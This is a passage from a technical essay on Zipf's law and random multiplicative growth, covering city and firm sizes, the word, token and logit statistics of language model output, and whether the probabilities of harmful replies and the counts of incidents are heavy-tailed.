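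Malevergne and colleagues estimate from US data on new and existing firms that the two rates differ by about 1.25 percentage points a year. This mismatch is small compared with the fluctuations in firms' growth, which have a standard deviation of between 30% and 50% a year. Putting these values into their formula gives a tail exponent between 1.07 and 1.14. Large fluctuations keep the exponent near 1 despite the mismatch, just as a large s² keeps it near 1 despite mean growth in the model with a floor.

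### Shocks must differ between groups

Members of a group must share their fluctuations, but different groups must not share theirs with each other. If a national boom adds 5% to every city, the total grows but relative sizes stay the same, so a city that was ten times as large as another still is.

If all groups had the same floor and received identical shocks, they would eventually become the same size. A run of bad shocks long enough to bring the largest group down to the floor would bring all the others there too, and from then on they would move together, apart from individual luck. One group's size, recorded over a very long time, could still follow Zipf's law. Sornette and Cont distinguish this distribution over time from the distribution across many separate processes. The two agree in a stationary state if the processes are independent, but they need not agree if all groups share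 a shock.

In practice, some of the variance will come from shocks that affect every group alike, and the rest from shocks specific to each group. Only the group-specific part spreads relative sizes. If s² is 0.01 and shared shocks account for 0.009 of it, the relative sizes evolve as if s² were 0.001.

In Gabaix's explanation for cities, the shocks are changes that affect a whole city but not its neighbours, such as a new tax, better schools or an earthquake. Shocks to single industries would not be enough, because a large city has many industries whose gains and losses would partly cancel out. He compared the larger and smaller halves of French cities between 1911 and 1990, and of Japanese cities between 1965 and 1985. In both countries, growth varied slightly more among large cities than among small ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits citywide shocks,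 since shocks to individuals or separate industries would have made growth vary less among large cities.

### There must be enough time

Even if every other condition holds, the sizes take time to approach the stationary distribution. When μ is zero, the logarithm of a population's size drifts towards the floor by s²/2 per step, with a variance of s² per step. In such a random walk, the slowest departures from the stationary distribution shrink as e^(−s²t/8), so the relaxation time is about 8/s² steps.

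| Standard deviation s | Mean growth that keeps k between 0.9 and 1.1 | Relaxation time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | within ±0.0005% | 80,000 |
| 0.1 | within ±0.05% | 800 |
| 0.3 | within ±0.45% | about 90 |
| 0.5 | within ±1.25% | 32 |

The first row uses the parameters that James and colleagues chose to match US cities. If each step were a year, the relaxation time would be far longer than cities have existed.

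Gabaix estimates faster convergence. He ran simulations from various starting distributions, most of them already fairly spread out, and found a tail exponent of 1.05 once the accumulated variance s²t had reached about 0.7. He puts the variance of city growth at around 0.1 per decade, which makes the waiting time about 70 years. His threshold is less than a tenth of the accumulated variance of 8 that corresponds to the relaxation time. The two figures measure different things, since an exponent fitted to the whole distribution can be close to 1 long before the far tail settles or the effect of an unusual starting point fades.

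The wait also varies a lot between countries. The variance estimates Gabaix cites for the twentieth century are 0.2 per decade for the United States and about 0.013 for France and Japan. By his threshold, US cities would need 35 years, but French and Japanese cities would need more than five centuries. He notes that growth in one period tends to continue into the next, which would raise the effective variance and shorten these times.

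New entrants can speed up convergence to Zipf's law. For firms, Malevergne and colleagues calculate that an economy only has to be much older than 5 to 12 years for this to happen. Firms in their calculation go bankrupt at 4% to 6% a year, so the sizes of firms in the distant past soon stop affecting the current distribution.

The power law spreads outwards from the floor. According to Sornette and Cont, at any finite time it extends only up to a certain size, beyond which the tail is approximately lognormal and falls faster. They also consider what happens if mean growth or its variance changes over time. If the changes are slow, the exponent in the lower part of the distribution can adjust to the current values. The far tail takes longer to adjust, so it may never match current conditions.

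### How well the fits support the model

James and colleagues fitted power laws to US counties and cities and to the output of their own simulations.

| Sizes | Tail exponent | Density exponent | Largest gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | 0.86 | −1.86 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| US cities | 0.96 | −1.96 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Simulation with a shared random rate | 0.91 | −1.91 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
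| Simulation with correlated individuals | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The largest gap is the greatest difference, at any size, between the data and the fitted curve in the share of populations below that size. For US cities it is 7 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the sizes came from the fitted power law. All four p-values are at or below 0.01, so an exact power law is a poor explanation of every row, including the model's output.

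This isn't surprising, because the density in the model bends gradually from 1/n to 1/n² around the crossover, and a finite simulation also has an incomplete tail. The bend may be why the simulation with a shared rate has a fitted exponent of 0.91 instead of 1. A large sample also makes small misfits statistically significant, and a gap of one percentage point can give such a low p-value only with many thousands of sizes. The test therefore rules out an exact power law but not an approximate one, and it isn't evidence against the growth mechanism.

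The exponents are not strong evidence for the mechanism either. The simulations match the cities by design, and other fits to US cities give different exponents. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites density exponents of −2.3 from Newman and −2.37 from Clauset and colleagues. With these added, the tail exponents in the table range from 0.86 to 1.37. The model could produce any exponent in this range with μ between about 0.07s² and −0.19s², so a match is a weak test of it.

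Small samples make the problem worse. Gabaix found a slope of −1.005 for the rank and size of the 135 largest US metropolitan areas, with a reported standard error of 0.01. In a later review, he corrected the standard error to 0.12, so slopes from about −0.8 to −1.2 are compatible with those data.

Barthelemy doubts that Zipf's law holds for cities in general. Across almost 2,000 published estimates from different countries and periods, the most common exponent is 1, but the estimates vary considerably. He also objects that simple multiplicative growth can't explain how abruptly some cities rise or fall in rank. Using migration data from the United States, France, Britain and Canada, he and his co-workers found that net flows between pairs of cities are heavy-tailed, so rare waves of migration can change a city's size much more suddenly than the small random steps of the diffusion equation.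 If he is right, a population model needs these shocks as well as a fluctuating growth rate, and Zipf's law is only a rough description of the result.

### Gibrat, Simon and Gabaix

Most of the argument is older than the paper by James and colleagues. In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, which on its own leads to the widening lognormal. In 1955 Herbert Simon added a steady arrival of new members. In his model, the tail exponent approaches 1 only as the probability of a new arrival approaches zero, and convergence then becomes infinitely slow. Gabaix used Gibrat's rule, added a floor on city size, and measured each city as a share of the total population, which gives an exponent close to 1 in a reasonable time. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes explanations of this general kind as the most popular in recent work on cities.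 Gibrat and Gabaix assume that growth rates vary as much in large groups as in small ones. James and colleagues start from individuals, derive this property from shared conditions or small correlations, and predict the group size at which it stops being true.

### Is fine tuning really unnecessary?

James and colleagues say their model produces Zipf's law without fine tuning, that is, without setting a parameter to a special value. This is partly true. If mean growth is zero, k is 1 for any variance and any distribution of A. For example, their simulation of correlated individuals has rare doublings instead of a series of small random steps, and the fitted exponent is still 1.00.

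But zero mean growth is itself a special value. In the simulation with a shared rate, the mean of λ is exactly 1. Lowering it to 0.999 would raise k from 1 to about 21. James and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters are very close to a critical point. They attribute this to the Poisson distribution and suggest using distributions in which individuals vary more.

That would help, because with s² = 0.01, mean growth could be a hundred times further from zero than in their simulation and have the same effect on k. But to keep the crossover at 10,000, the variance in one individual's number of successors would have to be 100 instead of 1. Since the mean is still about 1, a few individuals would need to have very many successors while most had none. This might describe people who move in large groups, but not ordinary births and deaths.

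Random multiplicative growth produces a power law more easily than it produces Zipf's law. *Instability and Information* (2015) notes that observable power laws do not require perfect tuning, although the mean of ln A must still be negative and close to zero. Zipf's law, which has an exponent of 1, also requires some reason for mean growth to be small.

Gabaix provides one by measuring cities as shares of the total. Shares always add up to 1, so the average share of a fixed number of cities cannot grow. If all cities have the same expected growth rate, each city's share has an expected growth of zero, however fast the country as a whole is growing. The floor disturbs this balance slightly, because it props up the smallest cities at the expense of the rest. Sornette and Cont give the resulting exponent as

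k = 1/(1 − f),

where f is the floor as a fraction of the average size. A floor at 1% of the average gives k = 1.01, and a floor at 20% gives 1.25.

In *Zipf's law for Atlas models*, Fernholz and Fernholz (2017) reach a similar conclusion from a model in which every member tends to decline except the smallest, which receives an upward push. They prove that the sizes follow Zipf's law if and only if the total stays constant on average and replacing members at the bottom involves a negligible share of it. They argue that most large systems meet both conditions, at least approximately, once any overall growth has been removed from the data.

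One of this argument's two limits is the number of cities. Under Zipf's law, the average size of N cities is only about ln N times the floor, or roughly ten times for 20,000 cities. A floor at 1% of the average would need about 10^43 cities. Malevergne and colleagues report a version of this objection by Blank and Solomon, who resolved it by letting the number of members grow in proportion to the total.

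The other limit is that the floor must rise with the average size. If a country's cities grow by 2% a year and the floor stays at one person, the cities grow far above the floor and their sizes spread out into a lognormal. Measuring each city's share of the total removes the need to set mean growth to zero, but requires the floor to grow as fast as the total. The model of James and colleagues has a fixed floor, so nothing in it keeps mean growth near zero.

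## Which distributions in language model output are heavy-tailed

The growth mechanism is relevant to language models only if their output has the kind of tail it explains. This second premise of the argument is ambiguous because "output distribution" can refer to at least five quantities, and evidence about one does not carry over to another.

| Quantity | Varies across | Upper limit | What a heavy tail would mean |
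|---|---|---|---|
| Word or token frequency | the distinct words in a body of text | the length of the text | a few words make up much of the text |
| Next-token probability | the tokens that could come next in one context | 1 | one token is likely, but thousands of unlikely ones keep a noticeable share |
| Whole-text probability | the possible replies to one prompt | 1 | some replies are many orders of magnitude more likely than others |
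| Elicitation probability | prompts | 1 | a few prompts produce much of the harmful output |
| Incident count | days or other periods | the number of outputs | a few days have a large share of all incidents |

### Word and token frequencies

The word "tail" refers to different words in the two forms of Zipf's law. On a plot of frequency against rank, the common words come first, and linguists call the rare words the tail. In the distribution of frequencies, the common words are the large values, so they form the tail. If frequency falls as 1/r^a, where r is rank, the tail exponent of this distribution is 1/a. A steeper slope among common words therefore means a heavier tail, but among rare words it means only that the writer uses fewer of them.

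Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, fitted one slope to the 2,000 most common words of each collection and another to the rest. Llama 3 8B rewrote the documents in eight human-written collections, and a ninth contained answers to the same questions by people and by ChatGPT. The model text had a lower slope than the human text among common words in eight of the nine collections, and a higher slope among rare words in all nine.

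*Comparative Statistical Analysis of Word Frequencies in Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts* (Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii, 2025) found the same pattern in 800 student essays and 800 essays by Nous-Hermes-Llama2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. For the common words, it used the Mandelbrot form, in which frequency is proportional to 1/(r + q)^s. The shift q flattens the curve for the few most common words, and s corresponds to a.

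| Text | Slope for common words, human → model | Slope for rare words, human → model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 1.06 → 0.95 | 1.65 → 1.85 | Huang and colleagues |
| Web search passages | 0.89 → 0.85 | 1.65 → 1.77 | Huang and colleagues |
| Scientific papers | 0.89 → 0.89 | 1.73 → 1.79 | Huang and colleagues |
| Answers by people and ChatGPT | 1.02 → 1.01 | 1.70 → 1.79 | Huang and colleagues |
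| Essays | 1.24 → 1.04 | 1.59 → 2.41 | Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii |

The slopes for common words correspond to tail exponents between about 0.8 and 1.2, so the frequencies of these words are heavy-tailed and close to Zipf's law, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

The large gap for rare words in the essays comes partly from misspellings. Words outside the 1,000 most common made up 10.4% of the students' essays and 4.4% of the model's, but in one student essay they made up 58%, nearly all of them misspelled. In a second set of essays, by students and ChatGPT, Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii found the two curves much closer. Neither followed a power law beyond about the 100 most common words.

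Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, reports much steeper slopes, 1.59 for eight million words of human text and 1.97 for eight million words of model text. Each slope comes from a single line fitted to all the ranks. The human text has 122,758 distinct words and the model text 46,260, so more than 95% of the points in each fit lie beyond rank 2,000. The slopes therefore mainly describe rare words, and they agree fairly well with those of Huang and colleagues.

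Massaro also counted phrases. For sequences of four words, the slope was 0.18 in the human text and 0.38 in the model text, because the models repeat stock phrases more often. "One of the most" occurs 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the model text. But the two collections do not cover the same subjects, so a narrower range of topics could explain some of the difference.

For larger models, the best evidence comes from *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026). They had six models from different developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, continue 100 short passages of news, biomedical writing, law, computer code and social media. They then fitted the Mandelbrot form to each model's token counts, both by subject and for all subjects together. The fit accounted for more than 94% of the variation on logarithmic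 axes in 34 of the 36 cases. With all subjects combined, s was between 0.95 and 1.03 for every model, which is close to Zipf's law. The token distributions of different models writing on the same subject were more alike than those of one model writing on different subjects.

The close fit is weaker evidence for the Mandelbrot form than it looks. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin cite a theorem that large independent samples from almost any smooth distribution resemble this form over a limited range of ranks. They also compared the Mandelbrot form only with the simpler Zipf law, and not with a lognormal. The Mandelbrot form fit better than the Zipf law in 35 cases.

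Their method of counting may also have helped. They split all the text into tokens with Llama 3.1's tokeniser. Such tokenisers start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) found that each round of merging brings token frequencies closer to Zipf's law. But for ordinary human text, the choice between words and tokens matters little. *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) found average tail exponents of 0.98 for words and 1.01 for tokens in six long literary and philosophical works, each in five languages.

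*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares power-law and lognormal fits to the word frequencies of Llama 2 and Mistral output over ten generations of training on model-written text. The power law fits better in every generation, though possibly by a modest margin. The word frequencies thus stayed heavy-tailed under repeated retraining, but the slope a fell from 1.07 to 0.82 for Llama 2 and to 0.86 for Mistral. This means the tail exponent rose from 0.93 to about 1.2. Filtering the training text for quality prevented most of this change.

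### The effect of temperature

Mikhaylovskiy also had eleven open models write texts of at least 24,000 tokens, each starting from one random token, at temperatures from 0.4 to as high as 2.5. Before instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, most models produced text that fit a power law about as well as human books do, but only at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.2. The larger Llama models came closest between 1.3 and 1.5, but their text always fit worse than human text. Instruction training raised the temperature at which the fit was best, while model size had no clear effect on it.

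At low temperatures, long texts fall into loops. For *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them* (2025), Mikhaylovskiy gave two small models the opening of *Moby Dick* to continue. At a temperature of 0.1, one of them repeatedly wrote about devouring a man, a whale and a ship. The loops disappeared at around 0.8. At high temperatures, both models wrote gibberish.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found the same differences between human and model text at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. The likely reason is that their models rewrote tens or hundreds of thousands of short documents, so each reply had its own subject and little room to fall into a loop. Mikhaylovskiy got similar results whether the models started from no prompt or from 2,000 tokens of *Tom Sawyer*, so the absence of a prompt does not explain the difference. Temperature therefore probably matters less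 for the combined word counts of many short chatbot replies than for those of one very long text.

The effect was more gradual in LSTMs, an older type of network. *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) reports that lower temperatures gave steeper slopes, and that the slope matched that of Dickens's works at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9.

### Next-token probabilities

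Word counts combine thousands of contexts, but a model computes a new distribution for every token it writes. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to e^z, where z is its logit.

Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, reported a simple pattern in these scores. They ran ten models with up to 3 billion parameters on ten books and sorted the logits in each context from largest to smallest. Over the top 2,000 tokens, the logit at rank r was close to

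z = μ − α ln r,

where μ and α are constants for that context. The average slope α was between 1.41 and 1.70, depending on the model. Within a model, the slope was usually steeper in contexts where the next token was easier to predict.

This implies a Zipf-like distribution, because e^(μ − α ln r) is proportional to r^(−α). Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T, so the exponent changes from α to α/T.

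For example, suppose α is 1.6 and only the top 2,000 tokens can occur.

| Rank of token | T = 0.5 (exponent 3.2) | T = 1 (exponent 1.6) | T = 1.6 (exponent 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 44% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.00000002% | 0.0007% | 0.012% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.6 hardly changes the probability of the tenth most likely token but makes the thousandth about 17 times as likely. At T = 1, the probability that the next token's rank exceeds r falls roughly as r^(−0.6) while the pattern holds, so the rank has a heavy tail, cut off at the end of the vocabulary.

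The pattern may not hold for the top-ranked tokens, which matter most. In the example at T = 1, the top ten tokens account for 83% of the probability but only ten of the 2,000 points used to fit the line. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) examined more than 100,000 next-token distributions from Llama 3.1 and found a power law only in the middle ranks, with an exponent of about 1.8.

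A straight line is also weak evidence for a power law here. When Narashiman and colleagues sorted random numbers from a bell curve, a line fitted them just as well. Its slope was only about 0.3, and untrained models had a slope of about 0.2, so the steep slope in trained models comes from training. But multiplying every logit by five would make the slope five times steeper and leave the line equally straight. Logits that followed a wide enough bell curve could therefore match both the slope and the fit, and the probabilities would then be lognormal. *Mirostat* (2020), which describes a method for choosing tokens, had already assumed a Zipf-like distribution. That may be a good enough approximation for choosing tokens whether the true distribution is a power law or lognormal.

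### Whole-text probabilities

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m.

The logarithm of P is therefore a sum of m terms. This sum is approximately normally distributed, and P is approximately lognormal, if the length is fixed, no small group of tokens dominates the sum, and distant tokens depend only weakly on one another.

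Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the token probabilities are independent, each with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of P, the probability of a whole 400-token reply, then has a mean of −400 and a standard deviation of √400 = 20. A typical reply has a probability of about 10^(−400), and one standard deviation is a factor of 10^20. P cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because it cannot exceed 1, but that limit is 20 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale, so it makes no practical difference to the shape of the distribution.

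The average per token, by contrast, has a standard deviation of only 20/400 = 0.05, which shrinks as texts get longer. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) derives that, in a long text generated by a language model, the average surprise per token is close to the average implied by the model's own distributions. This supports treating the logarithm of P as a sum whose average stabilizes, but it does not establish that the sum follows a bell curve, so the lognormal is still a theoretical expectation here rather than a measured result.

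Weak dependence is one of two conditions that could fail. In the *Moby Dick* experiment, Mikhaylovskiy found that correlations between words fell slowly, as a power law, over distances of up to about 2,000 words at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. Such long-range correlations widen the spread of P and can distort the bell curve. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) point out in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that these correlations are separate from Zipf's law, which concerns only how often each word occurs.

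The other condition is fixed length. In randomly typed text, the probability of a particular word falls exponentially with its length, while the number of possible words grows exponentially. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length* (2025) shows that together these produce a Zipf-like law. A mixture of replies of different lengths need not be lognormal either.

Kühn and Rosenow note that one cannot work out the effect of temperature on whole texts by rescaling the texts' probabilities. Suppose a reply starts with the token A (60%) or B (40%). After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B there is only one. The B reply is therefore the most likely single reply, at 40% compared with 6% for each A reply. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to add up to 1. This lowers the chance of the B reply to 31%, even though it was the most likely reply,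 because A is the more likely first token. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole replies would instead raise it to 82%.

P is a product of random factors, but each factor is a probability, so P can only shrink or stay the same. Unlike the populations in the model of James and colleagues, it has no members that reproduce or share conditions, and no floor or inflow pushes it back up. In the example, each new token lowers the typical probability tenfold and widens the spread, so there is no stationary distribution. The Kesten condition, E[A^k] = 1, cannot hold for any positive k if the factor A is never above 1 and sometimes below it. For texts of a fixed length, the multiplication leads to the widening lognormal, as it does for cities without a floor.

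### Elicitation probabilities across prompts

A prompt's elicitation probability is the total probability of all replies to it that show a given harmful behaviour. This probability can vary enormously from prompt to prompt. If its distribution across prompts is heavy-tailed, a few prompts could produce much of the harm, and a test that happened to leave them out would make the model look safer than it is.

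Any power law in these probabilities must stop at 1. Suppose the density of elicitation probabilities falls as 1/p², as in Zipf's law, from p = 10^(−8) up to p = 1. The mean, which would be infinite without the upper limit, is then about 1 in 5 million, and each of the eight tenfold ranges of p produces an eighth of all harmful outputs. Only about one prompt in 11 million is in the top range, with an elicitation probability above 10%, so a test of a million randomly chosen prompts would miss all such prompts about nine times in ten.

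This example is hypothetical. To find out whether real elicitation probabilities follow such a pattern, researchers have to measure them prompt by prompt, as Jones and colleagues did.

### Incident counts and the harm per incident

An incident count is the number of harmful outputs in a given period, such as a day or a week. If incident counts were heavy-tailed, most periods would have few incidents and a small number would have very many. Overdispersion does not imply a heavy tail, since the counts for the services with gamma-distributed error rates were overdispersed but not heavy-tailed.

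A count cannot exceed the number of outputs, so this tail is truncated too. Suppose a service sends a million replies a day, and the probability of at least n incidents is 1/n for every n up to a million. The average is about 14 incidents a day. A Poisson count with that average would practically never reach 50, but here one day in 1,000 would have at least 1,000 incidents. A year of records would have about a 70% chance of containing no such day, and anyone relying on them could easily mistake the service for a much steadier one.

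The harm from a single incident has no comparable ceiling. Bad advice might waste an hour of someone's time or lead to a very large financial loss. Suppose the number of incidents a service has each year follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, and each incident causes a loss of at least $1,000. If losses have a tail exponent of 1, one incident in 10,000 costs more than $10 million, so such a loss happens about once in 1,000 years. Total harm can therefore be heavy-tailed even when the number of incidents is not. The size of a loss depends on what people do with an output, so we can't infer its distribution from word frequencies or incident counts.

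### How much of the second premise holds

The evidence supports the second premise well for word and token frequencies, at least among common words. It partly supports the premise for next-token probabilities, but most of that evidence comes from small models, and the tail in rank is long but may not be a power law. For texts of a fixed length, theory predicts a lognormal distribution rather than Zipf's law.

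None of this is evidence of heavy tails in elicitation probabilities or incident counts. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin note that their six models differ in how they refuse requests, yet the models' token frequencies follow nearly the same curve. If a model's rate of harmful replies rose from one in ten million to one in a million, there would be ten times as many incidents, but its word frequencies would hardly change.

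## Other explanations of Zipf's law and how to tell them apart

Language models learn from human text, whose word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law. A model that imitates this text well will therefore produce Zipf-like frequencies even if nothing inside it grows. Several other mechanisms could also produce the law, in human text or elsewhere, without random growth under shared conditions.

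### Inheritance from the training text

During training, a model predicts each token of human text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

Suppose "whale" makes up one token in 10,000 of the training text, but the model gives it an average probability of one in 20,000. Raising its score slightly in every context would reduce the average training loss. If the average probability were too high, lowering the score would reduce the loss. When the loss is at its minimum, every token's average probability equals its frequency in the training text. The model therefore reproduces the whole frequency curve, regardless of what process produced it.

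The match is exact only when the context is human text. When the model generates text, its own tokens become the context for later ones, so small errors can build up. Temperature and instruction training also change the probabilities. Inheritance therefore predicts token frequencies that are close to those of human text but moderately different, and most measurements show this. It also explains why Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin found that token frequencies were more similar across different models generating text on one subject than across different subjects for one model.

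Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives further properties of models from Zipf's law in their data. Suppose the probability that a statement gives the r-th most common fact is proportional to 1/r^a, with a above 1. Then t statements cover roughly the t^(1/a) most common facts, and the facts still unseen make up about t^(−(a−1)/a) of all statements. A model's avoidable errors should therefore fall as a power of the amount of training text, as they do in experiments. The predicted exponent for text is about 0.2, but one experiment that Dębowski cites found 0.095.

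The argument's third premise concerns growth in language models or their use, but inheritance from the training text explains word frequencies without such growth. Inheritance does not explain why human text follows Zipf's law, and Huang and colleagues accordingly complain that earlier studies found the law in generated text without explaining it well enough. Inheritance also explains less about elicitation probabilities and incident counts, because the training text does not record how often a new chatbot will give harmful replies to each prompt. If those quantities are heavy-tailed, they need another explanation.

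### Mixing groups with different typical frequencies

*Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) showed that Zipf's law can come from a hidden variable, an unobserved condition that affects many observations at once.

For example, suppose someone picks a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and tosses it 100 times. A particular sequence with K heads has a probability of 1/(101 × C), where C is the number of sequences with K heads. The table ranks the sequences, starting with the most likely.

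| Heads or tails, whichever is fewer | Probability of each sequence | Ranks | Last rank × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 101 | 1–2 | 0.0198 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,100 | 3–202 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 1 in 499,950 | 203–10,102 | 0.0202 |
| 3 | 1 in 16.3 million | 10,103–333,502 | 0.0204 |

Under Zipf's law, rank times probability is constant, and in this example it hardly changes. With a single fair coin, all sequences would be equally likely. The law comes entirely from mixing coins with different biases, without any growth process.

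Schwab and colleagues simulated 100 two-valued variables that shared a normally distributed hidden variable. The simulation followed Zipf's law closely when the hidden variable had a standard deviation of 1 or 100, but not when it was 0.1, because the hidden variable then had almost no effect. The law also held when the variables differed from one another or influenced each other directly. Patterns of firing and silence followed Zipf's law both in recordings from a blowfly's motion-sensitive neuron and in a simulated neuron whose firing rate simply tracked the same moving stimulus, with a short pause after each firing.

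Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, give a simpler explanation that also covers single words. Under Zipf's law, every tenfold range of word frequencies makes up about the same share of the running text. For example, if the word at rank r occurs 100,000/r times, ranks 11 to 100 account for about 226,000 words of the text, and ranks 101 to 1,000 and 1,001 to 10,000 account for about 230,000 each.

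The exact relation is

r × P = S,

where P is the probability of the word at rank r, and S is a smoothed density of running words on a logarithmic scale of frequency. Zipf's law holds exactly if S is constant, and approximately if S varies much less than P. For example, if P varies by a factor of a million and S by a factor of ten, the average slope on logarithmic axes lies between −0.86 and −1.2. The frequencies must cover a wide range, but they need not be evenly spread.

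Groups of similar items usually cover only a narrow range of frequencies, but combining groups with different typical frequencies produces a wide range, provided that range has no large gaps. For words, Aitchison and colleagues propose that the hidden variable is the part of speech. There are a few common conjunctions and many nouns, most of them rare. In their data, words as a whole follow Zipf's law, but the words of any single part of speech, except perhaps verbs, do not. The part of speech explains 58% of the variance in log frequency.

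This result counts against theories that treat all words alike. If a word's class had nothing to do with its frequency, nouns would be like a random sample of the vocabulary and would follow Zipf's law too. But 42% of the variance remains within the classes. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that verbs also divide into classes, but the explanation can't be falsified if classes can be divided until each covers a narrow range of frequencies. They leave it to linguists to explain why parts of speech have such different frequencies.

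For long sequences, mixing follows the same arithmetic as Taylor's law. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length n, so Zipf's law requires the spread of their log probabilities to be proportional to n. If the elements are independent, the variance of the log probability is proportional to n, so the spread is proportional only to √n. A hidden variable that makes all elements more or less predictable together makes the variance proportional to n² and the spread proportional to n. A hidden variable that changes only which elements are active, and not how predictable they are overall, does not produce Zipf's law.

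Mixing does not explain Zipf's law in zebrafish antibody sequences. Sequence length was a plausible hidden variable, because there are few possible short sequences and many possible long ones. But Aitchison and colleagues found that length explained less than half of the variance in log frequency in 12 of 14 data sets, and that sequences of a single length still followed Zipf's law in all 14. They regard random growth and decay, which another group had modelled, as the most likely cause.

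### Taylor's law from varying frequencies

Allegri and colleagues propose a baseline for Taylor's law that requires no growth. Suppose each sample contains N words, and a certain word occurs n times, where n follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ. The word's underlying frequency θ varies from sample to sample. For a given θ, the mean and variance of n are both Nθ, so the law of total variance gives

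Var(n) = N E[θ] + N² Var(θ).

Writing μ for the mean count N E[θ], this becomes

Var(n) = μ + Ωμ², where Ω = Var(θ)/E[θ]².

The two terms are equal when the mean count is 1/Ω. If a word's frequency typically varies by half its average, Ω is 0.25 and the terms are equal at a mean of four occurrences per sample.

The formula resembles the one for cities with a shared growth rate. But here each sample can have an unrelated θ, like the online services that draw a new error rate every day, so b = 2 is not evidence of growth.

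Differences in Ω between words can also produce what looks like a single power law. Suppose a rare word has a mean count of 1 and Ω = 10, and a common word has a mean count of 100 and Ω = 1. Their variances are 11 and 10,100, and a straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 1.48. If the samples were twice as long and Ω stayed the same, each word's variance would almost quadruple, so b is close to 2 for both words. The slope is only 1.48 because the two words have different values of Ω.

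Allegri and colleagues tested the formula on articles, books, microbes, forest trees, LEGO sets, stock trading and other data. They split the samples in two, grouped components by their Ω in one half, and estimated Ω for the same groups in the other half, because using the same samples for both steps would have made the agreement partly automatic. The estimates agreed in all the data except gene activity.

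They also compared the formula with a simple power law within groups of similar Ω. The formula was the better model for most groups in 22 of 26 data sets, and the four exceptions were all data on gene activity in different tissues. The margin was often small for text, where the power law was the better model for between 31% and 44% of the groups. Common function words such as "the" had an exponent near 1, because their frequencies barely change between documents, while other common words had an exponent near 2.

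The baseline explains much less about Zipf's law. Allegri and colleagues assume that the underlying frequencies have a density proportional to θ^(−γ), which gives a Zipf exponent of 1/(γ − 1) when the frequencies are ranked. In English and Italian books γ is about 2.0, so the exponent is about 1, but among microbes in seawater γ is only 1.4. They say that their framework does not explain where these differences in frequency come from, and that the exponents may depend on mechanisms specific to each system. Random growth could be one of those mechanisms. Their result therefore weakens Taylor's law as evidence for growth but does not settle what causes Zipf's law.

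### Random typing, costs and the reuse of words

Random typing produces Zipf-like frequencies with no language at all, because longer words are rarer but there are more of them. Suppose a typewriter has m equally likely letters, and the probability of a space is q. A word of k letters then has a rank r of roughly m^k and a probability proportional to ((1 − q)/m)^k, so its probability falls as r^(−a), where

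a = 1 − ln(1 − q)/ln m.

*Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) derives this law in detail. With 26 letters and 18% spaces, a is 1.06.

Real languages use only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. To answer this objection, *Zipf Distributions from Two-Stage Symbolic Processes* (Berman, 2025) keeps only about m^(γk) words of length k, with γ below 1. The derivation leads to a = 1 − ln(1 − q)/(γ ln m), but the printed formula divides the whole exponent by γ. With γ = 0.6 and the same alphabet, the derived formula gives 1.10 and the printed one gives 1.77, while the fit to Berman's simulation gives 1.32. A power law can still hold after most strings are removed, but this simulation confirms neither formula.

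More seriously, random typing makes all words of the same length equally common, but in English "and" is far more common than "ant". Aitchison and colleagues also show that random typing is a mixture, with word length as the hidden variable. The words it produces follow Zipf's law only when different lengths are combined.

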